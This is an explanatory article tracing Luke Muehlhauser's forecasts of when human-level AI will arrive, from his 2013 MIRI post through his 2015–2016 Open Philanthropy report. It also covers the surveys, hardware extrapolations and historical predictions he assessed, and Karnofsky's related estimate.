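# Luke Muehlhauser's views on when human-level AI will arrive, from 2013 onward

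## What did Muehlhauser argue in "When Will AI Be Created?"

Luke Muehlhauser is a researcher and grantmaker who has written since the early 2010s about when artificial intelligence (AI) will match human ability. He was executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) from 2011 to 2015, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. MIRI is a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000. By 2012 it worked on the safety of smarter-than-human AI, and it was called the Singularity Institute until after its summit that year. Muehlhauser then moved to Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation now called Coefficient Giving, where he studied AI forecasting and later led grantmaking on AI governance, meaning the laws, institutions and company practices that shape how people build and use AI. His main early statement on dates is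 *When Will AI Be Created?*, a MIRI blog post from May 2013.

### What a timeline states

An AI timeline is an estimate of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. A single year is a poor estimate because it doesn't show how sure the forecaster is. A fuller estimate spreads probability over many years. Its median is the year by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will have reached that level. A confidence interval gives a range instead. For example, a forecaster whose 70% confidence interval is 2030 to 2100 thinks there is a 70% chance that the true date falls between those years.

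A forecast needs to define the level of ability as carefully as the date. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is AI that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical human. In *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, Muehlhauser (2015) defined it more exactly as a machine that can handle 95% of the occupations that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics lists, matches the median-skilled paid worker in each, needs no more than six months of training, and costs no more than 10,000 times as much as that worker. A forecast that changes any of these numbers is about a different event, which may have a quite different date.

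Transformative AI, a term Open Philanthropy adopted later, is defined by its effects, as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. AI that sped up scientific research enormously might meet that definition while still failing at many ordinary jobs, so a forecast for transformative AI should not be read as a forecast for HLMI.

### His view in 2012

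In a 2012 Q&A on Reddit, while he ran the Singularity Institute, Muehlhauser said he had a "pretty wide" probability distribution for the first superhuman AI, with a mode around 2060, provided that no other existential catastrophe came first. The mode is the single most likely year. It falls earlier than the median in a distribution with a long tail of late dates, so we cannot infer from it the year by which he thought superhuman AI was 50% likely. He added that many people in AI expected superhuman AI sooner, including Rich Sutton, a leading figure in reinforcement learning.

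The same year, he and Anna Salamon published a chapter, *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, arguing for a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100. In drafting it, they warned against overconfidence in both directions. Being 90% confident of success within a decade seemed misguided to them, because the field had a long history of confident false predictions. It also seemed wrong to be 90% confident that AI would not arrive this century, because machines had already passed many tests that once looked hard, and better hardware and automated science might speed up the work. Whole brain emulation, copying a brain into a computer in enough detail to run it, might also be a fairly straightforward engineering problem.

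### Why the date matters

Muehlhauser wrote the 2013 post just after several journalists had published forecasts. Kevin Drum of *Mother Jones* expected AIs as smart as humans by 2040, and writers at *Forbes* and *The Economist* seemed roughly to agree. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, by contrast, thought AI was probably several centuries away. Muehlhauser discussed Aaronson's view with Jonah Sinick a month later in the email exchange *Can we know what to do about AI?* (2013), and described the post as his reply to it.

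Informed people's estimates ran from a few decades to a thousand years, and a government or charity has reason to act differently depending on which end of that range it believes. Aaronson, for example, had asked how anyone could act sensibly on AI risk given so much ignorance. Muehlhauser asked whether he would still object if he accepted the dates in the post. Aaronson said no, because if he put "any significant weight" on AI within a few decades, his views about the most pressing tasks would almost certainly be different.

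How far away AI is also affects which kind of work looks useful. Muehlhauser wanted Sinick, who was doing research for him, to look into the idea that narrowly targeted action can rarely steer a specific, distant event. If that is right and AI is far off, MIRI's mathematical research on safe AI looks less promising than broad improvements such as better decision-making institutions.

### Surveys, hardware and software

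The 2014 study guide *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, written for readers of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, outlines Muehlhauser's argument. The argument starts with expert elicitation, which means asking specialists for dates or probabilities. Muehlhauser suspected that the surveys suffered from sampling bias, for example because pollsters reached optimists more often than others, and he thought this made the surveys of little use.

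The results of surveys from before 2013 varied a great deal with who took part. At a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence, a line of research that aims directly at human-level systems, the median date given for human-level AI was 2040. At a 2006 meeting for the fiftieth anniversary of AI as a field, 82% of respondents said human-level AI was more than fifty years away or would never come, though many of them may not have been AI experts.

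Researchers' estimates also depend on how the question is worded. The economist Robin Hanson asked researchers what share of the distance to human level their own sub-area had covered in the past twenty years. Most said 10% or less. At a steady pace, that means about two centuries from start to finish, far longer than researchers say when asked for a date.

The study guide makes a rough check of the size of the sampling bias, using public predictions that MIRI had collected. Since 2000, predictions by researchers in artificial general intelligence had looked like the more optimistic half of predictions by AI researchers in general. From such comparisons, the guide estimates that the total bias shifts the median by no more than a few decades. This weakens Muehlhauser's objection somewhat, because moving a median of 2040 thirty years later gives 2070, which is still this century. The optimists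 may also have known more about their own field.

Muehlhauser would have doubted the forecasts of even a perfectly representative sample of experts, because forecasting human-level AI is not among the kinds of task at which research has found that experts predict well. Weather forecasters find out the next day whether they were right and can adjust, but people who forecast HLMI are predicting a one-time event that may happen after they retire, so they get almost no chance to learn from error. Expert predictions also contradict one another, as Armstrong and Sotala found from a database of 95 of them in *How We're Predicting AI*.

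The main alternative was trend extrapolation, usually from computing hardware. The forecaster estimates how much computation a human brain performs, projects the falling price of computing, and finds the year when that much computation becomes affordable. Drum based his date of 2040 on this kind of reasoning, according to AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* (2015), and the inventor Ray Kurzweil mostly based his date of 2029 on it too.

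Muehlhauser objected that AI needs software as well as hardware, and that software looked like the bottleneck. Hardware trends can at best help us predict when the hardware will be ready. The roboticist Hans Moravec acknowledged this limit in 1978, when he projected cheap brain-equivalent hardware within ten years, and thinking machines at about the same time if software "kept pace". In his 2015 report, Muehlhauser illustrated the point with honeybees. Computers had probably matched the computing power of a bee's brain for quite a while, yet engineers still could not build tiny robots that find their own energy sources in the wild and work together to build a home.

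One could still save the method by adding some years for software, but Muehlhauser reported in 2015 that every such allowance he had seen seemed to be based on gut feeling.

Software progress is also hard to extrapolate, because it is often less smooth than hardware progress and hard to measure well. Computing power can be measured in operations per second for a given price, but there is no agreed unit for how much of general intelligence programmers have worked out. If the missing pieces are new mathematical ideas, the pace of past progress may be a poor guide to when the next one will come. For example, mathematicians did not solve the 23 problems that David Hilbert posed in 1900 at a pace anyone could have usefully extrapolated. They solved one within the year and another in 1935, while the eighth, which includes the Riemann hypothesis, was still open in 2013.

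This part of the argument seems to describe the limits of one method well, but it does not by itself favour late dates, because software that advances in jumps could also arrive early.

### Events that could break the trend

Over several decades, Muehlhauser argued, a major disruption could also change the pace of AI development. He named eight. Four of them would mostly slow it down:

- an end to Moore's law, the long-running trend of ever more transistors on a chip
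- the depletion of low-hanging fruit, so that each further advance takes more effort
- societal collapse
- a disinclination to proceed, for example because of widely held safety concerns

The others would mostly speed it up:

- a tipping point in development incentives
- breakthroughs in cognitive neuroscience that reveal the brain's algorithms for general intelligence
- human enhancement that accelerates progress in many fields, including AI
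- quantum computing

In 2015, Muehlhauser returned to one of these, the tipping point in incentives, and wrote that in retrospect one might argue it was "happening precisely as I was writing about it". He relied on the AI scientist Stuart Russell, who had pointed out that several applications of AI had recently become good enough to be worth money outside the laboratory. Past that threshold, even a small improvement can earn large sums, which attracts investment that pays for further improvements. According to Russell, industry had probably invested more in AI in the previous five years than governments had since the field began.

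In the post, Muehlhauser listed the tipping point as something that might happen over a long period. Within about two years, he thought it might already have been under way. Other things being equal, that is a reason to expect AI sooner than we would based on the older pace of research.

### The two-sided bound

Muehlhauser concluded that one should not be confident either that human-level AI is less than 30 years away or that it is more than 100 years away. Counting from 2013, those limits are 2043 and 2113.

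What this excludes depends on how much probability counts as "confident". The likeliest figure is 70%, which is also the level at which he stated his own interval in 2015. On that reading, a reasonable forecaster gives AI by 2043 a probability below 70%, so more than 30% must fall after 2043 (or on AI never arriving). The same forecaster gives a date after 2113 a probability below 70%, so more than 30% must fall before 2113. Here is how four invented forecasters fare:

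| Forecaster | AI by 2043 | AI by 2113 | Median date | Within the bound? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65% | 90% | before 2043 | Yes |
| B | 10% | 35% | after 2113 | Yes |
| C | 75% | 95% | before 2043 | No, too sure of an early date |
| D | 5% | 25% | after 2113 | No, too sure of a late date |

A and B both meet the bound, although their medians are more than seventy years apart. The bound therefore doesn't determine a median, and it would be a mistake to cite the post as predicting AI in, say, the 2060s. A and C could even have the same median, because they differ in how much probability each leaves for being wrong.

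The surveys that Muehlhauser distrusted also fall within the bound. The study guide gives medians from a recent set of them: a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. These imply a little over 50% by 2043, well below 70%. If "confident" meant 90% instead, the bound would be looser and all four forecasters in the table would fall within it.

The bound counts somewhat against Aaronson's view, since someone who thinks AI is probably several centuries away may well put more than 70% of the probability after 2113. But it does not require significant weight on AI within a few decades, which was the point on which Aaronson said he would change his mind. A forecaster could give AI no chance before 2043 and a 35% chance by 2113, and still satisfy both limits. Muehlhauser seems to have had more in mind than the limits, since he asked Aaronson to imagine holding "roughly the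 same probability distribution" as the one in the post.

The argument also does not fully justify the numbers. If surveys and trends are both unreliable, that is a good reason for a wide distribution, but it does not tell us where to centre it. Someone who already thought AI was centuries away could accept every criticism of the forecasting methods without changing their mind. Giving AI more than a 30% chance of arriving before 2113 requires some positive reason to think it might come this century, such as those Muehlhauser and Salamon gave in 2012.

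Fallenstein and Mennen used a different method in 2013, in an analysis that AI Impacts also lists. They reasoned from the age of the field, then about sixty years, and got a median of about sixty more years until a clear sign that human-level AI was imminent. This method at least gives a central estimate, but it uses very little information, and the estimate is for a milestone slightly earlier than human-level AI itself.

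### How to forecast better

Muehlhauser thought forecasters could become more accurate by using known methods, such as making quantitative predictions. Forecasters who give many events a 70% chance can later check whether about 70% of them happened, but they can't test a claim as vague as "AI may come fairly soon," because no outcome would prove it wrong.

Forecasters can also name signposts, concrete developments that would show which scenario is unfolding by whether they happen by a certain year. If forecasters say in advance how each result would change their estimate, signposts give them some of the feedback that a single distant event cannot.

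Aggregation means combining many people's predictions so that errors in opposite directions partly cancel. It does less to correct an error that everyone shares, and a sample made up mostly of optimists will still give an optimistic average.

Decomposition breaks a complex question into simpler ones. For AI, a forecaster might estimate progress in hardware and software separately. The study guide suggests starting by running different versions of a program on the same benchmark problems and working out how much of the improvement came from better software and how much from faster machines.

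## What did Muehlhauser estimate at Open Philanthropy in 2015 and 2016?

Muehlhauser (2015) wrote the report *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* to inform Open Philanthropy's study of the risks from advanced AI. He answered the title's question with "Very little," and gave a 70% confidence interval of about 10 to about 120 years for the arrival of HLMI. His 2013 bound had been too loose to show which dates he favoured.

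He did no literature search for the report. He had followed the small field of HLMI forecasting closely since 2011, and he relied heavily on recent work by Katja Grace and Paul Christiano at AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts. He revised the report in April, May and July 2016 but did not change the interval.

### A more exact definition of HLMI

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom coined "high-level machine intelligence" for a survey in 2012 and 2013. They defined it loosely, in terms of "most human professions" and "a typical human". Müller and Bostrom (2016) later wrote in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that it might have been better to specify what "most" meant, and whether they had in mind most professions or the professions that most working people do. One expert had replied that they could not tell what a "typical human" was.

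Muehlhauser replaced the loose wording with his four-part test: 95% of listed occupations, the skill of the median paid worker, six months of training and at most 10,000 times the human cost. The skill standard is higher than Müller and Bostrom's, since the median paid surgeon operates far better than a typical human. But the cost limit is very high. If a worker costs $50 an hour, a machine that costs $500,000 an hour still passes. HLMI in this sense could therefore exist for years before employers had any reason to replace many people with it.

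Muehlhauser wanted this precision because published forecasts rarely had it. Two forecasters who give different dates may be predicting quite different events, and he saw no clear way to combine their answers. He also preferred to define the milestone by what machines can do rather than how they do it. Abilities matter more for risks and benefits, and he thought they were probably easier to predict. For example, it is easier to forecast how much computation a given sum will buy in 20 years than which chip design will supply it.

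The test's numbers can be adjusted. Someone who cares mainly about jobs might ask when machines could replace the median worker in 70% of occupations, with a year of training and at the same cost as a human. Someone worried about losing control of AI might pick a few occupations, such as AI research, computer security and negotiation, and ask when a machine could match the 90th-percentile worker at any price. Muehlhauser expected that a machine that had just reached any such threshold would already be far better than people at many other jobs.

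### The survey of the most-cited AI scientists

Muehlhauser had dismissed surveys in 2013 because of sampling bias, and in 2015 he still found fault with nearly all of them. In most, the participants were mainly people from outside AI, or were researchers and enthusiasts of HLMI itself, or had come into the sample by no objective rule. He thought one survey avoided all three problems. Müller and Bostrom had written to the 100 most-cited living AI scientists and asked each for the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, assuming no major disruption to science. Müller and Bostrom got these answers:

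| Chance of HLMI | Median year | Mean year | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2024 | 2034 | 33 years |
| 50% | 2050 | 2072 | 110 years |
| 90% | 2070 | 2168 | 342 years |

The standard deviation, which measures how far answers typically lie from the mean, shows that the scientists disagreed greatly, especially about the late dates. Respondents could choose any year from 2012 to 5000, so a few very late answers are enough to pull the mean decades past the median, and no early answer can pull it back as far.

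Muehlhauser used the paper's numbers. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gave different ones for the same group (2022, 2040 and 2075), according to AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*, but those are also the medians for all four groups that Müller and Bostrom surveyed.

Even this survey has weaknesses. Only 29 of the 100 scientists replied. Müller and Bostrom also left answers of "never" out of their averages. Across all four groups, 28 of 170 people gave that answer to the 90% question, so counting them would make its median later. To check whether sceptics had stayed away, Müller and Bostrom pressed 17 of the non-respondents to answer. Two did, and both expected HLMI earlier than the group's mean and median. Muehlhauser counted this as slight evidence against a bias toward early dates.

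He also worried that people who have no idea when HLMI will arrive may pick a date between ten and fifty years away, because anything sooner may feel unreasonable when nobody can see a clear path, and anything later may feel overconfident. From a chart of past predictions, he judged by eye that the median forecast had moved about one year later with each calendar year. If that is right, many of the dates came more from habit than from measurement. He still gave the surveys some credit, because experts could have agreed that HLMI was at least a century away, and they had not.

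Muehlhauser wanted someone to repeat the survey every three to five years with more participants. Researchers did run similar surveys, but with authors at machine-learning conferences instead of the most-cited scientists. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015, updated until 2024) lists the median dates for a 50% chance as 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. The 2016 survey used a harder milestone, machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, so these dates do not show how opinion about Muehlhauser's HLMI changed.

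### From the brain's computation to a date

Muehlhauser's other main evidence was the hardware method that Drum and Kurzweil had used. Grace (2015) had recently put numbers into it. Computing power is often measured in FLOPS, the number of arithmetic operations a machine does each second. She estimated that running a machine at 10 trillion FLOPS cost about $1 an hour, and that this price fell tenfold roughly every four years. For the brain, she used an estimate that Moravec had scaled up from the retina, and three from Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, who had asked how much computation it would take to simulate a brain at different levels of detail. She then worked out when the machine would cost no more than a person paid $100 an hour:

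| Estimate of the brain's computation | FLOPS | Cost per hour in 2015 | Falls to $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, from the retina | 3 × 10¹³ | $3 | about 2009 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, firing of neurons | 10¹⁸ | $100,000 | 2027 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrical behaviour of cells | 10²² | $1 billion | 2043 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, chemistry of cells | 10²⁵ | $1 trillion | 2055 |

In the second row, the cost has to fall from $100,000 in 2015 to $100, which is three tenfold drops. At four years per drop, it gets there in 2027. Nearly all of the uncertainty is in the first column. Moravec's figure puts the crossing point in the past, yet nobody had HLMI in 2015. Either his figure was too low or hardware alone is not enough, and we can't tell which from this method.

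Muehlhauser drew on Grace's posts in his report and listed several objections. Estimates of the brain's computation differed by many orders of magnitude, and brains do not work much like computers. He also repeated his 2013 point that software was the more likely bottleneck. But better software can also make up for weaker hardware, so HLMI could arrive before brain-equivalent hardware is cheap. Grace (2015) gave an example from the board game Go in *How AI timelines are estimated*. The program MoGo played about as well when simulating 64 games as the weaker program FatMan did when simulating 1,024.

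In October 2015, Muehlhauser set out these objections but did not say how much weight the method deserved. He reported that most people who used it expected $1 million to buy human-level hardware between "a few years ago" and about 2055, and he found it interesting that this agreed so closely with expert opinion. In April 2016 he rewrote the section to say that the approach had serious weaknesses and that "we are inclined to place very little weight on it". He now called the agreement with experts only "a bit interesting". In both versions he warned that the experts had probably read Moravec and Kurzweil, in which case the two kinds of evidence overlap.

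The revision also added the argument that hardware trends usually track operations per second, but progress can come from better algorithms, or from chips built for a particular kind of program, without changing that number much. Recent advances in deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, came partly from algorithms and partly from graphics chips, and he did not see how to determine how much each had contributed. Most of the objections were already in the 2015 text, so the main change in 2016 was how firmly he stated the verdict. He kept the concluding sentence that surveys and hardware trends together suggest HLMI this century, "but only weakly".

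### His interval and his ten-year prediction

Muehlhauser's interval of 10 to 120 years, counted from October 2015, runs from 2025 to 2135. He called the estimate "unstable" and "uncertain", and explained both words in a footnote. By "unstable" he meant that if he forgot his answer and someone asked him again, he might well say 15 to 90 years, or just as easily 10 to 150. By "uncertain" he meant that he did not trust the method he had used. He was sure that a fair coin had a 50% chance of heads. He might also give a major European war in the next 40 years a 50% chance, but he had no clear idea how to work out that probability.

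He was firmer about the near term. In the same report he wrote, "I confidently predict we won't have HLMI in 10 years", and he did not change the sentence in 2016. The prediction therefore runs to October 2025, or to July 2026 if counted from the last revision.

Muehlhauser relied partly on what he called path-specific forecasting, in which the forecaster lists what current systems lack, such as hierarchical planning or long-term memory, and guesses the shortest time in which researchers could supply it all. A forecaster can also use video games as a benchmark. In 2015 the most general AI system could not beat the whole library of games for the Atari 2600, a console from the 1970s, so one might guess that human-level play on every PlayStation 3 game was at least 15 years off. Muehlhauser admitted that he had seen nobody base such lower bounds on much more than gut feeling. The list would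 also make HLMI look further away than it was if one advance supplied several of the missing capabilities at once.

He suspected that the long-range numbers might also rest on gut feeling. When he changed someone's mind about one piece of their reasoning, their overall estimate rarely changed, and he thought this might be true of his own forecasts. The 2016 revision fits that suspicion, since he played down the hardware evidence but kept the same interval.

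### An illustration of what the interval implies

Muehlhauser gave no median in the report. We can work one out only by adding assumptions, and the ones below are not his.

Suppose the 30% he left outside the interval splits evenly, with 15% before it and 15% after it (or never). If his probabilities also follow a lognormal curve, which is a bell curve on a scale where each step multiplies the waiting time by the same factor, the median is the square root of the product of the two ends. For 10 and 120 years, that is √1,200, or about 35 years. If the probability is instead spread evenly across the interval, the median is the midpoint.

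| 70% interval | Median, lognormal | Median, flat |
|---|---|---|
| 10–120 years | 35 years (about 2050) | 65 years (about 2080) |
| 15–90 years | 37 years (about 2052) | 52.5 years (about 2068) |
| 10–150 years | 39 years (about 2054) | 80 years (about 2095) |

The instability he described hardly matters on the lognormal curve, because all three answers have medians in the early 2050s. The choice of curve matters much more, since it moves the median for his main interval by 30 years. It would therefore be wrong to report that he expected HLMI around 2050, even though that matches the median estimate of the most-cited scientists.

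Equal tails also fit poorly with his ten-year prediction, because they leave a 15% chance of HLMI by October 2025, which is high for something he confidently predicted would not happen. The lognormal version fits even less well, because its most likely date is about 2024. His alternative answer of 15 to 90 years fits better, giving HLMI only about a 7% chance within ten years. The tails may instead have been uneven. With 5% before the interval and 25% after it, a lognormal curve has its median at about 58 years, around 2074.

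These estimates are consistent with the 2013 bound. On the equal-tailed lognormal curve, HLMI has a little over a 40% chance of arriving by 2043 and about a 20% chance of arriving after 2113 or never. The flat version gives about 26% and 29%. These probabilities are all well short of confidence that HLMI will arrive by 2043 or that it won't arrive by 2113. The ten-year prediction was new, but it is compatible with the 2013 bound, since a person can rule out the next decade and still have no idea whether AI will take 30 years or 100.

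### Karnofsky's estimate for transformative AI

Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, published his own estimate in May 2016 in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016). He gave at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, by 2036. He was fairly confident that the most thorough investigation possible would also put the chance at 10% or more, and highly confident that it would put it at 1% or more.

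This is a forecast of a different event from HLMI. Karnofsky would count AI as transformative if it did the whole job of human scientists in developing a technology as important as those behind the industrial revolution, or if it did, at roughly human cost, work that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016. Something like surveillance or autonomous weapons could also count if the effects were large enough. He thought this was mostly an easier standard than HLMI, which seems right under Müller and Bostrom's loose definition. But under Muehlhauser's test, a machine that did 95% of occupations at 10,000 times the human cost would be HLMI, even though it might change very little until it became cheaper. At the rate Grace used, a 10,000-fold fall in price takes about 16 years.

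Karnofsky relied on Muehlhauser's review for the surveys and hardware trends and, like him, found little useful evidence in them. He put more weight on long discussions with three technical advisers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, who had been helping to list core unsolved problems in AI research. The list did not look especially long, and several problems seemed likely to share a solution, perhaps through further progress in deep learning. Taken together, the views of the people working on the list suggested at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years.

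Muehlhauser had also used a list of unsolved problems, but to argue that HLMI was more than ten years away. The two conclusions are compatible, because the problems could take more than ten years to solve and still have a real chance of being solved within twenty. Karnofsky's evidence is hard to check because, as he acknowledged, he could not share most of the conversations behind his view. He also acknowledged that the advisers were close friends, early in their careers and not a representative sample.

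Karnofsky's figure is also a minimum, so it doesn't show which of the two men expected advanced AI sooner. All the curves sketched above for Muehlhauser's main interval give HLMI more than a 10% chance by 2036, which is consistent with Karnofsky's estimate for a mostly easier milestone. Muehlhauser later restated that estimate as the organisation's view in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, and called it very contentious. In 2021, on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky gave transformative AI about a 50% chance by 2060 and about a two-thirds chance by 2100.

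## How reliable did Muehlhauser find past forecasts?

Many people distrust forecasts of human-level AI because earlier ones failed. Muehlhauser examined the record of those earlier forecasts in 2016, and in 2019 he examined how reliable long-range forecasts had been in general. Much of the early pessimism about AI forecasts came from Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 paper, the first large analysis of AI predictions.

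### The 95 predictions

The data came from MIRI, which had commissioned Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to search the literature for public predictions about AI. They collected 257 made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong turned each of the 95 into a single year. He used the midpoint when a forecaster gave a range, and the stated year when a forecaster gave a year with a 50% chance.

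The experts disagreed widely, often by fifty years or more. Predictions also clustered at roughly 15 to 25 years ahead. Armstrong and Sotala counted 62 predictions as expert, and 21 of those (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). One explanation is that a forecaster who picks such a date can claim to be working on something relevant, but will probably retire before anyone can prove the date wrong.

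Armstrong and Sotala called the cluster only weak evidence of such a habit among experts. They were more troubled that experts and non-experts gave such similar answers, since this suggested that the experts were guessing like everyone else. The 15 predictions that had already failed also looked much like the rest. That last comparison seems weak, because a prediction could have failed by 2012 only if its date had passed. A 1970 prediction that AI would arrive in 2050 could not be in that group, so short forecasts were bound to fill it.

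### The misread column

In May 2016, Grace reported in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that Armstrong and Sotala's comparison between experts and non-experts came from a misread spreadsheet. The public dataset had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. It did record how each forecaster had reached the prediction, and one possible entry was "expert authority". This seems to have meant either an expert who gave no reasons beyond intuition or a non-expert who relied on experts. That entry appeared for 62 predictions and not for the other 33, which matches the sizes of the two groups in the paper.

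An AI researcher who argued from a model could therefore count as a non-expert, and a journalist who quoted researchers could count as an expert. Kurzweil, Moravec and three others were in both groups.

Sotala (2016), in a post also titled *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and acknowledged that the claim that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from non-experts' had lost its support. Sotala still thought the broader conclusion that AI experts are poor at predicting dates was right, because experts contradicted one another, many past predictions had proved false, and psychologists had found that people rarely develop expertise at this kind of task.

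Grace did not have time to redo the comparison with people sorted correctly. Armstrong instead compared four groups, separating researchers in artificial general intelligence (AGI) from other AI researchers:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
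| All | 36% | 22% |

The data are sparse, but the groups look different. Armstrong still saw a preference for predictions of 10 to 25 years in every group except "others". Neither finding shows which group was more accurate.

The correction also affected Muehlhauser's 2015 report on timelines, which quoted a list of common complaints about AI forecasts from Grace's *Update on all the AI predictions* (2015). One complaint was that "experts and novices make the same predictions". In July 2016, Muehlhauser replaced those words with an ellipsis and explained the change in a footnote. His conclusions did not depend on them, because he had presented the complaints as ones that Grace found weak and that he did not necessarily find compelling either. He kept his reference to Armstrong and Sotala's table of the conditions under which experts perform well or badly, which does not use the dataset.

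### What he found in the histories of AI

By then Muehlhauser had done a historical study, *What should we learn from past AI forecasts?* (2016). He had often encountered the view that AI has been repeatedly overhyped, and that today's forecasts are therefore probably too optimistic as well. To check this, he read or skimmed several histories of the field, tracked down the original sources of many forecasts to read them in context, and asked himself what he would have believed at the time.

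He concluded that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. In 1962, the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would set off an explosion in scientific progress around 1978, and by 1970 he had moved a similar prediction to about 1994, give or take ten years. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. After about 1973, few experts seemed to discuss human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, partly because the early failures had made them careful.

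Muehlhauser thought the boom of the early 1980s, often treated as a repeat of the same mistake, was mostly about expert systems, programs that copy a specialist's decisions on one narrow task. One such program, R1, configured orders for new computers at the Digital Equipment Corporation, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. Companies could be very excited about such programs without expecting a machine that could do most human jobs.

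The collected predictions fit this reading. They include only three individual forecasts of HLMI or something like it between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extrapolated computing power and had little to do with expert systems. Senior researchers were also warning against hype. They introduced the term "AI winter" at a panel in 1984, near the height of the boom, because they feared that inflated expectations would end in disappointment.

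### Two famous quotations

In 1960, Herbert Simon, another founder of AI, predicted that by about 1980 machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do." People often quote this as a failed forecast of human-level AI. Muehlhauser found the full passage less clear, because Simon added that people would keep a comparative advantage in many kinds of work, including some manual jobs, some problem solving and face-to-face services.

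Comparative advantage depends on relative productivity. If a machine does ten times as much bookkeeping as a person and twice as much plumbing, the person still has a comparative advantage in plumbing, despite being worse at both. So Simon's passage is consistent with machines that can do everything. It might describe HLMI under Muehlhauser's own definition, which lets a machine cost up to 10,000 times as much as a worker. But Simon expected people to be only "somewhat less involved" in the daily work of organisations, which is a surprisingly small change if machines could do all of it. The quotation is probably best treated as ambiguous. Simon was clearly an optimist, though, since he had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years.

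The other quotation has a much worse source, a November 1970 *Life* magazine article by the journalist Brad Darrach about Shakey, a robot at Stanford. According to Darrach, Minsky had said that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human was three to eight years away. Minsky denied saying it as soon as he saw the article, wrote a long rebuttal, and later called the quotation "made up".

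Others supported his complaint. Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that many of the quotations were imaginary or completely out of context, and that Darrach described the robot doing things he had never seen it do. Darrach also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald", and wrote that Shakey could explore the moon for months without instructions from Earth, when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

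It is unclear what Minsky believed in 1970. He later said that he had agreed with John McCarthy, who put an intelligent system four to four hundred years away. But the earliest source Muehlhauser could find for McCarthy giving such a range was from 1977, and the earliest for Minsky endorsing it was from 1981. Minsky may have remembered his earlier views as more cautious than they were.

### The 1972 survey

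Famous quotations are a poor sample of opinion. The best evidence from the period is a survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence, which the British AI researcher Donald Michie published in 1973. Of the respondents, 27% expected computers to show intelligence at the adult human level in 20 years or less, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years. The figures total 101% because of rounding.

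*Michie and overoptimism* (Grace 2015), a post that followed up a suggestion from Muehlhauser, put the median answer in Michie's survey at fifty years, or 2022, which was further off than the thirty to forty years in almost all later surveys. The survey seems to have offered only about five choices, so someone who thought 35 years may have rounded up to 50. Still, the respondents look no more optimistic than researchers forty years later. Grace counted 63 answers to the survey, while the whole MIRI dataset had only eleven other predictions from before 1980.

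Michie described almost nothing of the survey's method, according to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, and the respondents do not seem to have been asked how confident they were. They were far more cautious than the famous quotations suggest, but about 59% still expected HLMI by 2022, and it had not arrived by then.

### What is left of the argument from hype

Muehlhauser's findings weaken the claim that experts have always expected AI too soon, which some people use to argue that today's forecast dates should be later. He found that the boldest forecasts came from a few people in one period, that the best-known of these forecasts may have been made up, and that the next AI boom was about something other than human-level AI.

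Sceptics may also have had less reason to publish. Muehlhauser noted that the great majority of early AI papers contained no forecast. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, said in the early 1960s that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future". At a 1961 panel, McCarthy and Minsky tried to persuade John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, to be more optimistic, but Pierce replied that he was "not at all converted".

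Part of the argument still holds, since the earliest public predictions do seem to have been unusually optimistic. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* reduces the 95 predictions to 65, mainly by removing duplicates, survey results and repeated predictions by the same person. The median prediction in this set puts AI 30 years away, and all six predictions from before 1980 put it sooner than that. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the chance of all six doing so would be 1 in 64, or about 1.6%. Later public statements also gave dates roughly a decade earlier than surveys of similar people, which is a reason to discount public statements more than survey answers.

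The collection is also narrow. Muehlhauser found that 5 of the 65 forecasts came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close group of futurists who had met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012, which together make up about 70%. (He listed another 29 as "other", which seems to be a slip, since only 19 are left.) MIRI's contractors had drawn on sources connected to MIRI. It had created LessWrong, the website that published most of Kruel's interviews, and its co-founder, Yudkowsky, was one of the futurists. Contractors with friends in machine learning might have found quite different forecasts. This weakens any conclusion drawn from the cluster at 15 to 25 years.

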